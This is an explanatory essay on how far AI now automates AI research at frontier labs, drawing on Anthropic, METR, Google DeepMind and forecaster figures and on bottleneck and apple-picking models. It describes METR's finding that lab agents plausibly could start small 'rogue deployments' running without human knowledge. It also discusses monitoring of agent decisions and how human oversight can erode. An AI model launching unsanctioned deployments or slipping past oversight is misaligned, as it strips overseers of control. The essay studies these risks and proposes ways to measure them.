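Epoch AI, a research organisation, produced the grades by dividing AI research into more than sixty tasks and rating how far current AI automates each one. Envisioning describes the scale as running from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At the levels in between, AI assists, collaborates, or leads under human supervision.

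To apply the scale, Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). It grouped the tasks into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the grades. More than 90% of the work reached at least the "collaborates" level, but none of it was fully autonomous.

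Claude was both the subject and the judge of this measurement, so the two copies could share a mistaken idea of what counts as leading. The rise since February is probably more reliable than the exact level. "Leading" means only that AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. A coding agent that spends an afternoon on an assigned problem could qualify, so the 26% figure could be reached without any persistent research agents.

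AI systems are often supervised without a person reading their work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much research AI performs, how well companies oversee their agents, and how they allocate computing power. IT之家 reports that in August, Anthropic's monitoring software checked more than a billion agent decisions and blocked about 0.002% of them, or roughly 20,000. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, but only the 50 or so with the highest priority go to a person.

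### What METR found at four companies

Between February 16 and March 16, 2026, METR studied whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concludes that the agents plausibly could start small rogue deployments but couldn't make them highly robust against efforts to stop them.

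The report's summary does not describe any agents setting research agendas or budgets at the four companies. This is only weak evidence that none did, because METR was investigating a different risk, and because the companies could redact non-public information or leave the study without anyone being told.

METR looked at Anthropic again from August to October, this time to find out how much AI was speeding up research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff examined internal data and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

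Other reasonable analyses of the data gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how well this applies to messier work. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. With a speed-up of 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9.

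Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) also reports that Anthropic stated in the public version of its August risk report that AI had not yet doubled the speed of research, but wrote in the private version that it plausibly had.

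The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the earlier pace, plausibly because AI is automating research. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said it had, based on what it expected from future models.

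According to Globaia's summary of METR's assessment, the speed-up came mainly from AI helping researchers, and AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers did report "signs of life". If METR is right, a company can roughly double its rate of progress while people still direct the most important work.

### Google DeepMind's figures

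Google DeepMind reported less acceleration. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, but says some components were automated with people still involved. According to Decrypt's coverage, about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to them.

An engineer can steer a code change without writing any of it, so the 88% doesn't mean that people wrote 88% of the code. Earlier in 2026, Google said that AI generated 75% of its new code, which developers then reviewed, according to The Decoder's *75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. The 88% also can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 26%, because the Anthropic figure covers many kinds of research and development tasks, not just code changes.

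In late November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes this as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors. Such help could be important without making the whole process much faster, if other stages still limit the overall speed. Practice may also have changed since the October report, and an interview is less rigorous evidence than a safety assessment.

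### Where these practices fit

All but one of the four arrangements are clearly in use:

| Practice | Closest arrangement | Who chooses the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude reviews a proposed code change | Single-answer service | People, through a standing rule |
| AlphaEvolve improves code for Google's chips | Search loop | People, who write the evaluator |
| Claude finds the cause of crashing training jobs | Task-bounded agent | The engineer on duty |
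| An agent delegates hours of work to other agents | Task-bounded agents, one inside another | A person at the top, agents below |
| Agents control some of the computing power for developing Gemini | Unclear | Depends on who sets the limits |

The last row comes from Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026). An agent that uses a fixed amount of computing power on an assigned experiment is still task-bounded. If it can take processors from one project because another looks more promising, it makes the kind of decision that defines a persistent research agent.

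### Do companies need agents or just prefer them?

Anthropic's history gives some evidence that agents do more than the services they replaced. Code output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. But the models were also getting better, and the comparison is with people pasting snippets from a chatbot, a much weaker alternative than a well-designed pipeline.

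The case of the crashing training jobs suggests that convenience is at least part of the explanation. Once someone had listed the settings, a simple program could have tested them one at a time. The agent usefully spared the engineer from working out which settings to list and writing that program during an emergency, but a bounded service might have done the same by writing the test program and then stopping.

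Some use of agents may reflect company policy. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* cites internal documents showing that Meta aimed for agents to assist with 55% of code changes in certain groups by the end of 2025. Engineers with such a target may use an agent where a simpler tool would do. Google continues to use AlphaEvolve, though, so bounded search evidently still works well where a good evaluator exists.

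None of these figures compares an agent with a bounded service on the same work. A company could make that comparison by giving each of a few hundred completed tasks to both an agent and a pipeline with the same model and budget, and counting the time engineers spent building the pipeline. If the pipeline produced equally good results but took days to set up, the company would be using agents for convenience. If the pipeline failed on tasks where each step depended on an unexpected result, agents would be doing something it couldn't.

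### Measuring a shift to persistent agents

The share of research that AI leads could rise from 26% to 90% without any persistent agents, if people kept assigning every task. To detect a shift toward persistent agents, companies would have to record who makes the decisions between tasks.

| What to record | With task-bounded agents | With persistent research agents |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the assignment | A person | Often an earlier agent session |
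| Tasks completed before a person changes the direction | One or a few | Many |
| What a new session receives | An assignment and the relevant results | Also a plan from earlier sessions |
| Computing power that agents can move between projects without approval | None | A substantial share |

Anthropic could start by recording who proposed each of the 15,000 tasks it has already collected. Weighting tasks by the computing power they used would also help, since one training run chosen by an agent may matter more than a thousand small fixes.

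The second row is easy to estimate. If people change an agent's proposed direction after a fraction r of tasks, independently each time, a line of work runs for 1/r tasks on average before anyone redirects it. The average is two tasks at r = 0.5 and 20 at r = 0.05. A company could go from two to 20 without changing its approval rules, because its staff agreed with the agents more often.

Reviewers might agree with an AI system's proposals because the proposals are good or because they no longer have time to examine them. A company could tell which by occasionally inserting a plan with a known flaw and counting how often reviewers catch it. It could also start some sessions with the measured results but without the earlier plan, and count how often the AI system chooses a different next step.

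## How long could research automation continue with tools alone?

The answer depends on what counts as a tool. If tools include services and search loops but not agents that choose their own steps, the tool-only period is already over in leading companies, where staff routinely hand agents hours of work. If task-bounded agents also count as tools, and only persistent agents that choose their own directions are excluded, the period may not have ended, since people at these companies still seem to decide what the agents work on.

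Some systems are hard to classify even under the looser definition. SLA's short sessions together direct a search for more than a day, much as a persistent agent would, but people set the target. If such systems count as tools, research automation can continue with tools alone until AI chooses the targets too. How soon that happens depends partly on how much the work slows down when people choose them.

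### How much the human part slows the whole

Suppose AI takes over a share p of research, measured by the time the work used to take, and does it s times as fast. If people do the rest at their old speed and the stages follow one another, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If tools speed up 90% of the work (p = 0.9) by a factor of 10 (s = 10), the work takes 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 of the original time, which is a speed-up of about 5.3. However fast the tools become, the speed-up can't exceed 10, because people still have to do the other tenth of the work. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

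| Share automated | Speed-up with tools 10 times as fast | Speed-up with tools 100 times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The formula makes the limit look more rigid than it is, because it treats the human part of the work as fixed. In the earlier example, a person spends one day of a ten-day cycle choosing. If tools do the other nine days' work ten times as fast, the cycle takes 1.9 days.

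People can direct research better by choosing experiments faster or by choosing better ones. If AI advisers halve the day a person spends choosing, the cycle takes 1.4 days and the speed-up rises to 7.1. If choosing takes as long as before but twice as many of the chosen experiments succeed, useful results arrive 10.5 times as fast as they originally did, which is above the formula's limit.

People can also work on several projects in parallel. While the tools run one experiment, the person can choose another, starting one every day instead of every 1.9 days. This gives ten times the original output without faster tools, and more people could start more experiments. But a project whose next step depends on the last result still has to wait for that result. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* criticises standard models of technological progress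 for assuming that enough parallel research can make technology advance arbitrarily fast.

A third possibility is to shift the mix of tasks towards those the tools have sped up. Suppose the person spends only half a day choosing and makes up for it by running twice as many experiments. This lengthens the cycle from 1.9 days to 2.3 if the tools are ten times as fast, but shortens it from 1.09 days to 0.68 if they are 100 times as fast, which is a speed-up of nearly 15 over the original cycle.

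The mix may also shift toward people. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of AI researchers, policy experts and forecasters. It describes one scenario, an "expanding pie", in which people keep finding that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. Research might then go very fast with people still at the centre of it.

### What eight times as much code implies

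Thomas Kwa of METR used Anthropic's figures on code output to estimate how much faster its researchers work. Kwa starts from a standard economic formula,

research output = Cᵃ × N¹⁻ᵃ,

where C is the amount of code, N is the amount of everything else, and a is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa assumes that a was one half and that N has not changed. Anthropic's eightfold increase in code per engineer would then have raised each researcher's output by a factor of 8^½, or about 2.8.

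This formula assumes that code can partly substitute for other work, so Kwa also varied how easy that substitution is. If substitution is hard, researchers would have moved much of their time away from coding, and AI must have made them about 23 times as fast at coding to produce eight times the code. If it is very easy, they would now spend nearly all their time coding and need to be only about four times as fast. Across a wide range of assumptions between these extremes, the estimate stays within 3% of 2.8. Kwa thinks the eightfold increase in code rules out a strict bottleneck.

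The estimate is much more sensitive to the value of the code. In an early METR trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold increase by a middle value of 1.8 reduces it to about 4.4-fold, and the formula then gives 2.1. Kwa also assumes that researchers divide their time in the way best for research, but they may write code because AI has made it more fun. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, and some colleagues at METR disagree with it.

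Research speeds up by less than the researchers do, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa cites a rough rule from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With the same compute, researchers who work 2.8 times as fast would make research 1.8 times as fast.

Anthropic's later 45-fold figure shows how easily this method can go wrong. The same two formulas imply that researchers work 6.7 times as fast and that research moves 2.8 times as fast, well above METR's estimate of 1.9 from all causes. New code may take months to improve a model, which could explain some of the gap, but much of the additional code probably has little value to research.

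### Improvements within reach

Even fast tools may run out of improvements they can find. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that picks apples cheaply but can't reach the top of the tree. In their model, the share of improvements still to be found is

λ × exp(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × exp(−r_H x_H).

Here λ is the share of improvements that agents can find, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds improvements per dollar. Both people and agents can find the improvements in the first term, but only people can find those in the second.

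As an invented example, suppose that agents can reach 40% of the improvements and find them ten times as fast per dollar as people do, and that $1 million spent on people alone would find 63% of all improvements. The best plan is to spend only on agents until another dollar would find as many improvements if spent on people, and then to spend only on people. Under this plan, agents get about $180,000 and find a third of all improvements. People would need about $405,000 to find as many. But spending more on agents, however much, could find at most another 7% of all improvements.

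Running an agent a second time adds less than running it once, because the second run looks for the same easy improvements. Each generation of agents therefore brings a jump in progress, after which people are again the better investment until a stronger model arrives. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that agents in March 2026 could achieve what a professional would in a week to a month on a well-studied problem.

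Their main examples come from the NanoGPT Speedrun. The Muon optimizer, a human invention, cut the training time by 21%, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Another human contributor saved 8% by borrowing a pattern of connections from a 2015 computer-vision network. Two patches by AI systems saved about 1.2% and 0.9%, one by replacing slow Python loops with library calls and the other by merging two operations on the graphics processor.

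This comparison is somewhat unfair, since Muon was introduced in 2024, when there was much more training time left to save. METR later gave agents the record program from March 2026, which trained its model in about 86 seconds, and spent up to $10,000 on each attempt. Claude Opus 4.8 cut the training time by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%. METR used interviews with two leading contributors and an AI judge's estimates to calculate that people need roughly 16 hours, or $2,500 of labour, for each 1%. The agents therefore cost several times as much as human labour would have for the same gains, although METR thought its setup wasted a lot of computing on experiments. The contest's maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and would have accepted only about half of the gains.

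The model doesn't distinguish persistent agents from bounded tools. If both can make the same discoveries, a developer loses nothing by staying with tools. But if a persistent agent could make even a few of the harder discoveries that tools can't, developers would have a reason to build one whenever progress with tools stalled.

### Whether small improvements are enough

Anthropic argued in June 2026 that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, come years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. AI is already good at this kind of work, so progress could speed up a lot even if AI never learned to choose directions well.

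Its best evidence is a test in which Claude has to speed up a program that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the original program leaves. This program had many easy improvements left (the low apples in the apple-picking model), whereas the speedrun's program had already been improved for two years.

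The speedrun's history supports part of Anthropic's argument, because small improvements did not run out. After the first 18 records, contributors cut the remaining time by 57% through many small changes, none of which saved more than 8%. METR's rough estimates also suggest that each further 1% reduction took about the same amount of work while the training time halved. But people found most of these improvements, and AI can't necessarily find an improvement just because it is small, as Opus 4.8's 1.5% shows.

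Anthropic also says that the acceleration would compound, which requires a further assumption. Suppose people still set directions, which made up 5% of the original work, and AI does everything else. By the bottleneck formula, research could then go at most 20 times as fast. For research to keep accelerating, each generation of models would have to reduce the human share, help people choose better directions, or find improvements that the previous generation couldn't.

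According to Cunningham and Shetty, self-improvement by agents that work without people sustains itself if there are enough undiscovered improvements just beyond the agents' present reach, and if finding them extends the next generation's reach by more than the previous gain. Otherwise each gain is smaller than the one before. Nobody knows how many such improvements there are.

### What would end the period

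Developers would have a direct reason to use persistent agents if these measurably outperformed bounded tools. Experiments with SLA and similar systems have not shown such an advantage, but they lasted days and people set the targets. A fair test would have to run for months, with the same model and budget on both sides. It would compare an agent that chooses its own projects with bounded tools working on projects chosen by a person or a short-lived coordinator.

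Even without such an advantage, the pressure to remove people grows as tools get faster. Suppose that an AI system also takes over the person's day in the ten-day cycle and works as fast as the other tools. If the tools are ten times as fast as people, the overall speed-up rises from 5.3 to 10. If they are 100 times as fast, it rises from 9.2 to 100, so a company would gain even if the AI system's choices were worth only a tenth as much as the person's. A bounded coordinator could provide the same gain, but a company in a hurry might not care whether it used that or an autonomous agent.

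Gwern expected competition to remove people from the loop for this kind of reason. Toner and colleagues also expect competitive pressure to make developers automate as fast as they can, even if those developers dislike losing oversight. A company would find it hard to keep a day of human work in the process if it believed its rivals had removed theirs.

The period of tools-only automation could also end without anyone deciding to end it. Anthropic's staff and models now produce far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue, so someone has to choose among them. If an AI system ranks them and people see only its top five, the system is already making most of the choice.

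### What would make it last longer

A shortage of computing power would weaken the pressure to remove people. Suppose that five of the nine automated days are a training run that can't go faster. With the other tools 100 times as fast, the cycle takes 6.04 days with the person and 5.05 without them, so removing the person saves only about a sixth of the time. A badly chosen experiment wastes five days of scarce processor time, so it is worth waiting for good human judgement.

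It isn't clear that research is close to this situation. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

Weak judgement in AI systems would also keep people involved. In November 2026, METR extended its tests to longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). One task was to design a new evaluation of AI systems. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, although they kept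 improving quickly on tasks that software can check.

Anthropic suggests that models may eventually acquire research taste, as they did the ability to explain jokes. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay on the study by Kirgis and colleagues, calls the agents' poor results an unresolved bottleneck but leaves open whether AI has to overcome it to improve itself. If models do acquire taste, bounded services might acquire it too, and then the choice between services and persistent agents would depend on cost and safety.

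Developers could also prolong this period on purpose by having only humans choose projects and allocate computing power. One company can do this alone, though it would lose some speed. For a broader slowdown, Anthropic thinks that several leading developers in different countries would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to verify that the others had stopped. It expects that it would slow down or pause if they did. A rule that banned only persistent agents would be less burdensome but probably harder to verify, because a company can make a task-bounded agent persistent by changing its stored notes and permissions.

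### Forecasts and what they assume

Published forecasts mostly give dates for full automation, not for the first persistent research agents. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder, as AI that the leading company would choose to keep for coding over its human software engineers. One of its forecasting methods estimates how quickly the extra speed that AI gives engineers is doubling and extends that trend. A company could pass this milestone and stay in the tool-only period, since people could still choose every project.

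Their next milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, is harder to combine with human direction. A company that had one would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this will probably happen in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development substantially. They moved their forecast earlier because of METR's estimate for Anthropic. Cotra calculates that superintelligence would follow within a year if the acceleration compounds, but calls this a naive extrapolation.

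Other forecasters expect full automation to take much longer. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Ege Erdil's median date for it is 2040. Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Daniel Kokotajlo, who works with Lifland, puts the chance above 50%.

None of these dates marks the end of the tool-only period. A company could let persistent agents choose projects years before AI can replace its whole research staff, if the agents save enough time. It could also automate all of its research with short-lived coordinators. Whether those still counted as tools would depend on how much of a plan their records carried forward.
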